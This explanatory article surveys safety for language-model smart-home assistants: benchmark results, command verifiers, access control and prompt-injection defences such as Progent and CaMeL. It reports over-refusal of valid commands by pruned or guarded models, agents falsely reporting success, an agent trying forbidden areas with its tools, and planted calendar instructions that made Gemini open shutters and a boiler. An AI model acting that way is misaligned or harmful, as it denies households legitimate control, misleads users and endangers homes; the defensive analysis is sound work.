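The best-known result from HomeBench is GPT-4o's success rate of zero on instructions with several invalid operations, which probably makes the model look worse than it is. Four worked examples in the prompt raised the rate to 61.9 per cent. Even without them, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 55 per cent on these instructions. (F1 combines the share of a model's operations that are correct with the share of the required operations that it produced.) HomeBench requires one error code per operation, and the instructions contain 2.3 operations on average. A model that answered each instruction with a single error code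 would therefore have an F1 score of about 61 per cent and a success rate of zero. If GPT-4o did something like this, many of its failures were refusals in the wrong format, which would not have set off any device.

Scores on mixed instructions are also low partly because these instructions contain 6.2 operations on average, and a model must get all of them right. A model that gets each operation right 86 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets them all right about 39 per cent of the time (0.86^6.2). This is close to the result for o3-mini, which had an F1 score of 86 per cent and a success rate of 38.5 per cent.

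Li and colleagues also sorted GPT-4o's errors, some of which fell into more than one group. In about 43 per cent, the model overlooked something in the description of the home, such as the current volume of a media player or the absence of an air purifier. In about 28 per cent, it refused a valid request, such as dimming a light that was off. About 34 per cent were format errors, some as small as quotation marks around "fan_only". A parser could repair the quotation marks, but catching a command for an absent air purifier requires checking the device registry.

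The 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Models trained on HomeBench can also now handle nearly all of its requests as originally worded. In the November 2026 tests by Masood and colleagues, the small model Qwen3.5-4B got 78.8 per cent of such requests right with a prompt alone and 99.8 per cent after training. But when the researchers changed the homes and the wording, the trained model scored only 69.8 per cent overall. It refused just 24.5 per cent of the requests that it should have refused because the home's description left out a capability they needed. Trail, which chooses from the registry, scored 85.3 per cent overall and 88.5 per cent on those requests.

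Other recent results cover mainly valid requests. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 together with the software around it. The trained model beat GLM-5.3, a larger model, by 4.9 points on HomeBench's valid instructions for several devices. In *SMH-Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 94 per cent of simple control tasks when it could query the home first, but 64 per cent of tasks that involved setting up an automation. In tests by Jung and colleagues, the same model identified the right device 95 per cent of the time when users named it aloud, but 72 per cent of the time for requests such as "turn off the AC in my room", where it had to work out who was speaking. Published HomeBench scores on invalid requests are hard to find for the leading models of late 2026, so the 2025 table is weak evidence of how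 those models would handle such requests.

A high score on invalid requests can also be misleading, because an assistant that refused every request would score 100 per cent. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues at Amazon (2026) removed parts of small models to reduce the computation they need, then retrained them. After one method removed half of Qwen3-4B, the model withheld action on 99.9 per cent of HomeBench's infeasible requests, but it also refused 80.8 per cent of the requests it should have carried out. The full model refused 7.7 per cent of those.

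### Two stages, one of them made of rules

*Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes DS-IA, a system that puts a check of this kind between a model and the home. In the first stage, a language model receives the request and a snapshot of the home. It checks whether each room exists, whether the device is there and whether the device supports the action, then labels the request valid, invalid or mixed. The system rejects invalid requests immediately. For valid and mixed requests, the model writes the tool calls in a second stage, with the first stage's reasoning in its prompt.

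Ordinary code then verifies each call. It represents a call as a room *r*, a device *d*, a function *f* and parameters *p*, and passes the call only if

*r* is in the home, *d* is in *r*, and *f* is among the functions of *d*.

The code replaces each call that fails the test with an error and keeps the others. If someone asks in one sentence to turn on the bedroom lamp and a nonexistent kitchen dehumidifier and to lock the front door, the lamp turns on, the door locks, and the assistant explains that it found no dehumidifier. The test doesn't check a call's parameters *p*, so a request for 35 degrees would pass if the nursery had a heater with an adjustable temperature, even if the heater couldn't reach 35.

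On HomeBench with Qwen2.5-7B, DS-IA raised success on single invalid requests from 14.1 to 87.0 per cent and overall success from 30.0 to 58.6 per cent. But success on single valid requests fell from 67.0 to 50.4 per cent. Jin and colleagues call this a slight loss, but about half of these ordinary commands failed. Few households would keep using an assistant that failed this often, although a stronger model might reduce the loss.

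In Jin and colleagues' test of 1,000 tasks, the system rejected 83.3 per cent of single invalid requests without the first stage and 88.7 per cent with it. Jin and colleagues credit the first stage's language model with the improvement on invalid requests, but most of the protection was there without it and most likely came from the second stage's rule-based verifier, which takes little compute. The first stage also nearly doubled the text the model processed, from 3.0 to 5.8 million tokens (word fragments), though Jin and colleagues argue that most of the addition is input, which costs less to process than output.

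A verifier cannot catch every mistake. For example, a user asks for the dehumidifier in the store room, which doesn't have one, and the model writes a call for the dehumidifier in the study. The call can pass the verifier because the room, device and function all exist. DS-IA avoided this mistake because its first stage rejected the request before any call was written.

### Acting rashly and asking too often

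The model that sent the command to the study was running inside *SAGE*, an earlier system that Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues (2023) built to let a language model decide every step itself. SAGE can look up a user's habits, read a device's documentation, operate the device or ask the user a question. It completed 75 per cent of 50 difficult household tasks, against 30 per cent for earlier systems. Rivkin and colleagues noticed that the ability to ask questions could make the agent over-cautious, so that it asked the user things it could have looked up. They discouraged this in the prompt and left the right balance as an open problem.

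Jin and colleagues tested DS-IA and SAGE on the same 50 tasks, using GPT-4o-mini. On clear tasks, which need no clarifying question, DS-IA succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and SAGE 42.9 per cent. On ambiguous tasks, where the system should ask a question, both scored 75 per cent. These percentages would match 30 and 18 successes on 42 clear tasks, and 6 each on 8 ambiguous ones. Eight tasks are too few to show that DS-IA asks as reliably as SAGE when it should.

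Their HomeBench comparison with SAGE contains an error. They report an overall success rate of 1.8 per cent for SAGE, but also 48.6 per cent on single valid requests and 29.8 per cent on single invalid ones. These two categories make up three quarters of HomeBench's test set. Weighting all five categories by size gives an overall rate of about 29.5 per cent, and the same calculation reproduces the published totals for DS-IA and the plain model almost exactly. SAGE therefore did about as well as the plain model, although the published total makes it look far worse.

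Whether a question is worthwhile depends partly on what is unclear. Jin and colleagues borrow three kinds of ambiguity from AmbiK, a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks:

- **Preference.** "Make me a hot drink" could mean tea or coffee, and only the user knows which.
- **Common sense.** "Put the milk away" almost certainly means in the fridge, so a question would be a nuisance.
- **Safety.** "Heat the soup in the bowl" is dangerous if the bowl is metal and the appliance is a microwave.

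DS-IA's labels of valid, invalid and mixed don't separate these. Instead, DS-IA uses the state of the home to resolve some ambiguity. If one bedroom lamp is on and the other is off, "turn on the lamp" must mean the one that is off. If both are off, it should ask which one. This inference is sensible for lamps, but with two heaters, one of them behind a curtain, it could start a fire.

A simple rule would explain the difference. If *p* is the probability that the software has understood the request, *H* the harm of a wrong action and *A* the annoyance of a question, asking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *H* > *A*. Trail calculates something like *p* by multiplying the probabilities of the chosen room, device and operation, and refuses if the product is below 0.27. Three choices at 65 per cent each give 0.65³, or about 0.275, which is just enough to act. So Trail can carry out a command even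 when its own probabilities suggest that it has probably misunderstood. That may be acceptable for a lamp, but Trail uses the same threshold for a front door.

### After the command

A command that passes every check can still fail on the way to the device, and the device's reply may not show this. A smart socket can report that it is on while the lamp plugged into it has a dead bulb. A *read-back* queries the device afterwards to confirm what happened. It is stronger evidence when it comes from a separate sensor, because a heater's reported setting of 21 °C does not show the temperature of the room.

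*ADF-EA*, a 2026 paper from Huawei by Li, Liang and colleagues, addresses this problem with a system in which a developer writes a contract for each thing a device can do. The contract specifies when the command may run, what it should achieve, what evidence would establish that, and what to do if the evidence is missing. In the contract for a simulated heater, the command accepts targets from 20 to 100 °C. For the target they studied, the command has succeeded only when a separate sensor gives three consecutive recent readings between 79 and 81 °C, even if the heater has acknowledged the command.

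The difficult case is a command with an unknown outcome. Suppose a user tells a smart feeder to give the cat one portion, and the connection drops before the feeder replies. If the software cannot observe anything that shows whether the cat was fed, no program can guarantee all three of a fed cat, no double portion and an honest report to the user. To be sure the cat eats, the program must send the command again, which gives a double portion if the first command worked. Li and colleagues prove the general version of this, and note that remote calls between computers have long had the same problem.

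A scale under the bowl would solve this problem, as would a request number that the feeder stores so it can ignore repeats. For many devices, sending a target instead of a change is enough. "Set to 19 degrees" has the same result if it arrives twice, but "2 degrees cooler" does not. Trail uses the current reading to convert relative requests into targets.

ADF-EA decides what may follow a command from the evidence:

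- If a reading shows that the command failed, the system may retry, provided the contract allows it and the limit on retries has not run out.
- If the command worked but something has since reversed it, such as a person closing a cabinet that the agent needs open, the system may repeat the action as a repair.
- If the outcome is unknown, the system may look again or stop, but not repeat the action.
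- If the result still holds, the system rejects a repeat as pointless.

Li and colleagues compared ADF-EA with plain forwarding of commands and with their own versions of two published methods, ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls. They tested each in 17 simulated situations with faults such as stale or missing readings. ADF-EA finished the task with adequate evidence in all 14 situations where it could properly be finished, compared with 12 for Verified Tool Calls, 11 for plain forwarding and 9 for ToolGate. It made no improper repeats, while the other three made 7 to 11 each, and it blocked none of the 53 legitimate commands it received. In a separate simulation, agents used the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to operate lights, doors and locks. With plain forwarding, 6 of 18 runs ended with a false report of success, while none did with ADF-EA.

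Caution can also leave a task unfinished. In three household runs, each agent put an object in a container, but the researchers withheld the evidence that it had done so. ADF-EA blocked every attempt to repeat the action, and the agents gave up with the container still open. The system also had some advantage in the tests, because the same team designed the faults, wrote the contracts and rebuilt the rival methods. Every test took place in simulation. Contracts can also be wrong. When the researchers froze theirs and tried six new combinations of tasks, one failed because the software misread a condition that already held.

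Undoing an action gets little attention in this work. The basic method is to save the old value before each command so that the software can restore it later. Before restoring it, the software should check that nobody has adjusted the device since the command. If the assistant raised the thermostat from 19 to 25 degrees and someone then turned it down to 21 by hand, going back to 19 would override that person. The reversal needs the same checks as any other command, since closing a window can trap a hand that wasn't there when it opened. Undoing a routine that the assistant created means deleting the rule and resetting whatever it has already changed.

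### Limits built into the device

Every check so far runs in software that can have bugs, work from an outdated registry or receive false readings. Limits built into the device still hold when those checks fail. A thermal cut-out disconnects an overheating heater, an interlock keeps a microwave from running with its door open, and a timer turns off a forgotten appliance. A mechanical restrictor that stops the nursery window after about 10 centimetres protects the toddler, whether the command to open it wide came from a parent or from anywhere else.

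IEC 60335-1, the general international safety standard for household appliances, has rules for remote operation, meaning operation by a command that can be given out of sight of the appliance. Someone must first set a control on the appliance to remote mode, and the appliance must show that it is in this mode. Its running time must be fixed before it starts, unless it switches itself off at the end of a cycle. The appliance must also have a stop switch that is easy to see and reach, and its own controls must take priority over remote ones. The standard makes exceptions for appliances that can run this way without creating a hazard.

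These rules predate home assistants built on language models but suit them well. A model that misheard a remark in the kitchen could not start an oven that nobody had set to remote mode, and an oven it did start would not run all night. However, the rules make an assistant that is meant to act before anyone asks less convenient, because someone must first walk over to the appliance.

They also don't cover cases like the fan heater plugged into the lamp's socket. The heater has no remote mode, but its owner left the switch on, so it runs whenever the socket supplies power. A cut-out will stop the heater from overheating internally, but it doesn't detect a curtain hanging nearby. Manufacturers also can't choose limits that suit every home.

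Software limits close to the device are a compromise. Li and colleagues mention the Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic previewed in August 2026. It describes standard drivers (programs that each operate a particular piece of equipment) that enforce safety limits. A model's output cannot override such a limit, but the limit can still fail if the driver is faulty.

These measures cannot stop a valid command that nobody wanted. When Masood and colleagues told Trail to make a room at 21 degrees "a bit warmer", it chose 26, which is well within the thermostat's range. When asked to secure the front door for the night, the largest of their Qwen2.5 models wrote one call to unlock the door and another to lock it, and the lock supports both. The instruction planted in the Tel Aviv calendar invitation would also pass these checks, because the flat had the device, the device could open, and a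 read-back would have confirmed that it had opened.

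## Deciding who may command which device

If the software checks only the state of the home, an eight-year-old could unlock the front door by asking the kitchen speaker. To refuse this command, the software has to identify who is asking and check what that person is allowed to do.

### One microphone and one account

Phones and laptops mostly have one user, so a login can handle nearly all access decisions. A kitchen speaker picks up the voices of the owners, their children, the babysitter and the television. He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, cite a Burger King commercial that made Google's speakers read out Wikipedia pages about the Whopper. They are more concerned about people who are allowed in the house, such as a child who plays with the devices in a sibling's room, a curious babysitter or an abusive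 partner, because a stronger password does little to stop them.

Device accounts don't reflect these differences. *Enabling Multi-User Controls in Smart Home Devices* (2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which one family member buys a device and links it to their own account, the whole home shares it, and each person has either complete access or none. In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) found that some products still lacked basic access control.

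An assistant built on a language model usually gets the same rights as the user's account. For example, when a user connects the Google Home app to the Gemini app, Google lets Gemini control every home and device the account can control, including any added or shared later.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call what can go wrong here the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, collected statistics about its own use. To let it save them, the engineers gave it the right to write any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed this because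 the compiler had the right to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

The user was not allowed to access the billing file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. The compiler had authority from both its own licence and the user who ran it, and it could not specify which one it was using.

A home assistant repeats this arrangement when it holds one broad access token, a string of characters that a program presents to show that it may act. The eight-year-old has no right to unlock the door, but the assistant sends the command with the owner's token, and the lock's service checks only the token. The stranger in the calendar attack on Gemini also had no rights in the flat and used the assistant's. Ordinary online services often have the same weakness. Karp points out on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C that a service acting on its own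 credential needs permission to read anything its users might name.

Tymshare's engineers first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two sources of authority, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a thing and authorise their holder to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and they could not give it one for the billing file unless they had one themselves. In a home, the child's conversation could start with capabilities for the lights and the music but not for the lock, so the model could not operate the lock.

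This protects against the child better than against the invitation, because when the owner is speaking, the conversation rightly holds the owner's capabilities, perhaps including one for the windows. A compiler's programmer can write code that always uses the user's authority for the user's output, but a language model works out each time which action fits which text, and planted text can influence the result. So the software around the model has to choose the capabilities to suit the task as well as the person.

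### Apps that held more rights than they needed

Even before language models arrived, smart-home apps often had more access than they needed. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined the source code of 499 third-party apps for SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform. Apps requested commands and readings in bundles, many of which were too broad. For example, an app that locks the door automatically needs only the lock command, but the bundle also contained unlock. The study found that 276 apps, or 55 per cent, had requested commands or readings that they did not use.

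Once a user had approved a device for any purpose, the platform also gave the app access to everything the device could do, however little the developer had requested. A battery monitor that asked to read a lock's charge could also open the door and set new entry codes. This flaw gave 213 apps, or 43 per cent, whole sets of device functions that they did not need.

Some apps appear in both counts, so the percentages can't be added together. The researchers counted an app only when they were reasonably sure, so both figures are low estimates. Excess rights don't prove bad intent. Sixty-eight apps used commands they had never requested, but the published examples are harmless, such as a wake-up light that also changes colour.

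In the researchers' tests, a hostile app posing as a battery monitor captured a new door code and sent it out by text message. In another test, they planted an extra code in a lock through an existing app that was only meant to lock and unlock it. SmartThings had a separate permission for entry codes, but it gave no protection, because any app the user had approved for the lock could set codes and read the lock's reports of new ones. Of 22 users the researchers surveyed, more than 70 per cent would have installed a battery monitor and given it access to a lock, while three (14 per cent) realised that it could steal the code. The researchers told SmartThings in December 2015. According to *'Smart home' security flaws found in popular system* (2016), the lock code was still exposed when they checked again the following spring.

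Fernandes and colleagues also point out that opposite commands carry unequal risks. Unlocking a door by mistake could let in a burglar, while locking it by mistake is only a nuisance. Similarly, turning an oven on is more dangerous than turning it off. A permission that covers the whole lock or oven can't allow the safer command without also allowing the riskier one.

### What households want to allow

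In a study by He and colleagues, 425 people in the United States each considered one of 22 actions, such as playing music or deleting a lock's log. They decided whether a spouse, a 16-year-old, an eight-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should each be able to do it always, sometimes or never.

Averaged over the actions, 93.5 per cent of participants would always allow a spouse, but only 18.1 per cent would always allow a visiting relative, 10.3 per cent a babysitter, 8.3 per cent the younger child and 0.7 per cent a neighbour. Answers also differed between actions on the same device. For a voice assistant, an average of 32.5 per cent would never let the other person play music, while 59.7 per cent would never let them order goods. People closer to the family were not always given more access. Fewer participants ruled out live camera video for a babysitter (33.3 per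 cent) than for a visiting relative (57.1 per cent), because the video might help the babysitter look after the child.

These percentages are imprecise because the 425 participants were divided among 22 actions, so only about 19 people judged each one. The 94.7 per cent who would never let an eight-year-old order online were probably 18 people out of 19. Participants were also paid online workers, and some had to imagine devices they had never used. The large differences between people and between actions are more reliable than any single figure.

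The study proposes that each access rule should name an action, a type of user and a context, such as the time or where the person is. The software has to treat unlocking a door and creating a standing instruction to unlock it as separate actions, because a babysitter who unlocks the door from inside poses little risk, while one who sets it to unlock whenever the bell rings poses a lot. Sensible defaults can spare the owner most of the work of writing these rules. For example, the answers support letting anyone at home adjust the lights, letting visitors use devices only while they are in the house, and preventing everyone from deleting the lock's log.

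Wrong refusals cause social problems as well as practical ones. Some participants feared that a spouse would feel distrusted if the system denied them access. Among people who would always grant access, 63.9 per cent said that being wrongly prevented from seeing whether a door was locked would be a major inconvenience.

Of the eight contextual factors in the survey, the current state of the device mattered to the fewest participants, 23.7 per cent on average. That figure is a poor guide to safety, because the survey included no high-wattage appliances and someone deciding how far to trust a babysitter is probably not thinking about a heater next to a curtain. Household permissions therefore cannot replace preconditions on the device's state.

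### Recognising the speaker

Rules about who may command a device work only if the assistant can tell people apart. Speaker recognition compares a voice with recordings from household members and accepts a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more household members, for example when one has a cold. He and colleagues wrote that in 2018 Google used speaker recognition to personalise answers, not for security. They warned that background noise causes errors and that an attacker could play back a recording of a household member.

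Companies now rely on voice recognition for a few decisions. In Gemini for Home, a household manager can restrict spoken searches of camera history to people whose voices match, and children with a matched voice always get filtered answers. Google describes no similar setting for who may operate which device, and gives no error rate for its voice matching. In May 2026, Google still excluded homes with a supervised child account from early access to the new assistant (Google, 2026). That avoids the problem in those homes, but in other homes a child without an account can still talk to the speaker.

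Amazon gives speaker recognition more weight in cars. Its *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* says a driver can unlock a vehicle with a PIN or by reaching an "authentication confidence level" of 400, and suggests creating a voice ID to help reach that level.

Even a recogniser with a low error rate can be fooled by someone who keeps trying. If it mistakes a child for a parent 2 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, a child who tries 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If the system stops after three failures, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a child who sounds like their mother today will probably sound like her tomorrow, but a limit on attempts still helps.

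Even perfect recognition would not have stopped the calendar attack. The owner was the one speaking, and the recogniser would have been right.

### Tokens and exposed devices

An access token's *scope* determines which operations a program can perform with it, and its lifetime determines how long it works. An owner may also be able to revoke it early. SmartThings used *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds them, and Fernandes and colleagues used a stolen one to plant a door code. A short lifetime would have left a thief less time, but planting a code takes seconds, so scope matters more for a lock.

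*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, from October 2026, used both kinds of limit in Home Assistant. Its agents were meant to repair failures, such as an automation that had stopped halfway, as well as operate devices. Home Assistant's interface for language models covers only the devices an owner has exposed and leaves out administrative work, so the researchers wrote their own tools for a broader interface, the REST API. Every tool needed a temporary token, which an authorised user could revoke from the settings page. The agents had no tools for the software that manages the operating system and the network.

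When the researchers asked an agent for information from those forbidden areas, it tried to reach them with the tools it had and failed. That is encouraging, but the trial was informal, with no count of attempts. The design also did not distinguish between speakers, so a child talking to the agent would have had the same powers as the owner.

Another reason to doubt whether agents should have these powers is that they were least reliable at the repairs for which the researchers had broadened their access. On HomeBench instructions that mixed valid and invalid operations on several devices, the best of six models reached an F1 score of 89.9 per cent. On 25 test cases about failures, such as power cuts and cloud outages, no model scored above 48.6 per cent with any of the four methods tested. With only 25 cases, the failure scores are imprecise, but they suggest granting repair rights for one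 repair at a time.

The list of exposed devices is a cruder limit than a well-scoped token, but it is easier for an owner to understand. It can also leave out a device whose rules the assistant cannot follow. According to the forum thread *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities*, Home Assistant does not expose an alarm panel to Alexa if arming it requires a code, because Alexa cannot take a spoken code for arming.

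### Progent: rights for one task

Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program should have only the rights that its current task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI agents by placing a rule checker between the model and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when their arguments meet certain conditions. The checker applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message so that the agent tries something else.

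Progent's tests did not include homes, but its method is easy to apply to one. Suppose the owner says, "Turn on the living room light and tell me what's on this week." Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model sees the request and the list of available operations, and writes two rules:

- allow `turn_on_device` when `device == "living room light"`
- allow `read_calendar` when `days <= 7`

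If an invitation steers the agent into calling `open_window`, the checker blocks the call because no rule matches it. The checker does not need to detect that the invitation is an attack.

Some tasks need rights that nobody can predict from the request. If the owner says, "Do the jobs on Anna's list," the agent must read the list to find out what they are. Progent therefore lets the rule-writing model propose a new policy after a tool returns its result. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

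*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and it takes effect automatically. If *P*′ allows even one call that *P* did not, it is an expansion and needs approval. To decide which it is, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true together. For each operation, the solver checks whether every set of arguments that *P*′ allows was already allowed under *P*. Swapping the living room light for the front door would count as an expansion, although the number of permitted calls stays the same. Between approvals, the agent's rights can only shrink, even if planted text completely fools the rule-writing model.

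On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, with little loss in ordinary work. On a second test, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. But in these runs the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee was not in force. The low figures therefore mainly reflect how well the model, GPT-4o, wrote the rules. Without updates to the first policy, 2.5 per cent of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did.

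Only 6 per cent of policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would face few questions. But a parent cooking dinner might answer them less carefully than a reviewer in an experiment, and Shi and colleagues list mistaken approvals among Progent's limits. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its protection depends on correct and complete rules, and because hostile text in a tool's result may lead an update to loosen them. The solver detects the loosening, but this helps only if someone refuses the update.

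A home would also need rules that depend on who is speaking and whether anyone is at home. Progent's rules cannot express this because their conditions refer only to an operation and its arguments. A developer could get around this by loading different rules for each recognised speaker. Progent supports layers of fixed rules above those for the task, and an explicit permission or prohibition in a higher layer ends the check, so a lower layer cannot override it. If the household's layer allowed everyone to use all the lights, a lower layer for the child could not forbid the lamp in the baby's room. The top layer should therefore consist mostly of prohibitions.

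Least privilege doesn't block a dangerous action when that action is what the user requested. If a parent asks to open the nursery window wide, the policy for that request will allow it.

### Keeping locks away from the model

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by refusing certain actions to everyone. When Google connected Gemini to home devices in 2024, it excluded some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors (Willison, 2024, *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*). According to Google's current help page, the Gemini app still cannot unlock a door or complete a security action that needs a PIN, and instead opens Google Home or provides a link to it. Gemini also skips any unsupported action in a routine, so users can't use routines to get around the ban.

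The rule now distinguishes between actions as well as devices. Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* includes "lock all the doors" and asking to see the backyard camera. The locking example fits the fact that unlocking a door is riskier than locking it, though viewing a camera can be sensitive even when nobody changes its settings.

Amazon leaves more to the owner. Alexa could lock doors before it could unlock them, and Consumer Reports describes unlocking as off by default. To enable it, the owner re-enters the account password and sets a PIN, which anyone unlocking the door by voice must then say each time. The lock maker Schlage (2023) says Alexa routines can include unlocking, so an owner has to consider what might trigger the routine as well as who might ask Alexa to open the door. According to its developer documentation, Amazon still supports unlocking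 through add-ons. When He and colleagues surveyed Apple's HomeKit in 2018, an owner could limit another person to viewing devices, or to controlling them only from inside the home.

A ban is the most dependable of these measures for the actions it covers, because it does not depend on recognising a voice or writing the right policy. But someone has to choose which actions to ban. Google's 2024 list protected doors and locks but allowed window coverings and climate control, and the attack in Tel Aviv the following year rolled up shutters and turned on a boiler. Google also lets people use a locked phone to operate some devices, such as smart lights, that 9to5Google describes as "non-sensitive". In one home, these could include the lamp's socket, even with the fan heater plugged into it.

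A ban does the most harm to people who depend on voice control. For someone who cannot reach the door or handle a phone, a spoken command may be the only way to let in a carer or get out in a fire. Google's substitute is a link to an app, which requires movements the person may be unable to make. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* (ElPell), a user complained that Gemini on a watch would not open the garage. A Google representative suggested using the phone app or returning to the older Google Assistant, which still allowed it. Returning to the older assistant works only while it remains available.

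A ban on unlocking doors seems better if the owner can lift it for a particular lock. The owner could allow unlocking only for certain people, only from inside the home, and never through a routine. Voice recognition should not be the only safeguard, because an illness that limits someone's movement can also change their speech, and the system might reject the person who most needs it. Lifting the ban makes burglary easier, but the people who live in the home are better placed than Google to weigh that risk against being unable to open their own front door.

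## Keeping outsiders' text from choosing the command

If permission rules let the owner open a window, they also allow a command to open it that a stranger has planted in a calendar invitation. The model may follow instructions in either the user's request or the invitation. It receives both in one string of text, an arrangement described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025).

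Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites pasted whatever a visitor typed, such as a name, into the middle of a database command, so a visitor could type part of a command instead. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command first and adding the visitor's text afterwards, as data that the database never reads as a command. Better detection of malicious input had not solved it, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Language models have no equivalent of the fixed command structure, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates orders from information. An assistant also can't ignore every instruction it reads, since users would want it to follow a checkout page's request to log in.

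Some developers train the model, or a separate classifier, to recognise hostile text. Others restrict what outside text can affect, whether or not the model recognises it as hostile.

### Recognising hostile text

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes Gemini's protections as of June 2025. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks so that it would ignore planted instructions. Google DeepMind also runs an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses (Google DeepMind, 2025).

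Google added five layers of defence around the model. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files. Gemini leaves out any material they flag, and gives no answer if they flag all of it. Google also adds text around the material to remind the model to do the user's task and ignore other instructions. The system removes suspicious links and doesn't load outside images, because loading them could send private data to an attacker. Users must confirm some risky operations, such as deleting calendar events, and are notified when a defence has stopped an attack.

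Removing links doesn't stop a planted command to open a window, and the notification appears only if another layer has caught the attack. The training, the classifiers and the reminders all depend on recognising or resisting the planted text, and if they fail, only the confirmation question could still stop the command.

In April 2026, Gavish described a central policy engine with rules for tool calls, links and "tool chaining". Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish doesn't list them, but an obvious one would stop Gemini from operating a home device after reading an invitation. That would have blocked the calendar attack, but also a request to read the calendar and set the heating. Google also generates variants of each newly discovered attack, retrains its classifiers on some of them and tests the classifiers on the rest. It runs simulated attacks with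 and without each defence, but Gavish gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how much any layer helps.

Tests of other classifiers are discouraging. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 simulated tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life, each of which requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. Pairing these tasks with planted attacks gave 560 attack cases. The table shows results in per cent for agents based on GPT-4o.

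| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text for the model) | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| PromptGuard2 (classifier) | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| ProtectAI (classifier) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

ProtectAI and PIGuard stopped nearly all the attacks, but they also stopped nearly all the work, because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. PromptGuard2 didn't interfere with ordinary work but prevented few attacks. When it did detect one, it discarded the tool's entire output, including information the agent needed. Training the model itself to resist planted instructions gave a better balance. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, completed 53 per cent of tasks under attack, and 9 per cent of attacks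 succeeded.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist these attacks better, perhaps partly because they were trained on the same widely used attack wording. But attackers can change their wording and try again, and a stranger can send several calendar invitations almost as easily as one. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. When researchers designed attacks for each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Narisetty and colleagues also quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred.

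### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user says, "Read my calendar, then set the heating for when I get home."

A *privileged* model receives this request and the list of available operations, but never sees the calendar. It writes a complete plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python, perhaps like this:

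```
events = read_calendar(day="today")
arrival = ask_reader("When does the user get home?", events, output=Time)
set_heating(device="hall thermostat", celsius=20, start=arrival)
```

Here, the device and the temperature come from the household's own settings, which the software supplied with the request.

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan line by line. The first line fetches the calendar. The second passes it to a *quarantined* model, which can read untrusted text but can't call tools, and stores the returned time as `arrival`. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, so `arrival` carries a label showing it came from the calendar. Before the heating command runs, a policy written as a short Python function receives the operation, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

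An invitation with a hidden instruction to open the window may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only supply a value for `arrival`. The plan has no line that opens a window, and nothing in the calendar can add one.

Separating the two models doesn't protect the values themselves. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan looks up Bob's email address in a set of messages and then writes to him. Planted text can't change the plan, but it can substitute a different address, which is why CaMeL also needs labels and policies. For the heating request, a sensible policy would treat the parts of the command differently:

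| Part of the command | May it come from the calendar? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | No | An invitation could replace heating with unlocking |
| Device | No | An invitation could choose the fan heater by the curtain |
| Temperature | No | The household's settings already supply it |
| Start time | Yes, within set hours | Only the calendar shows when the user will be home |

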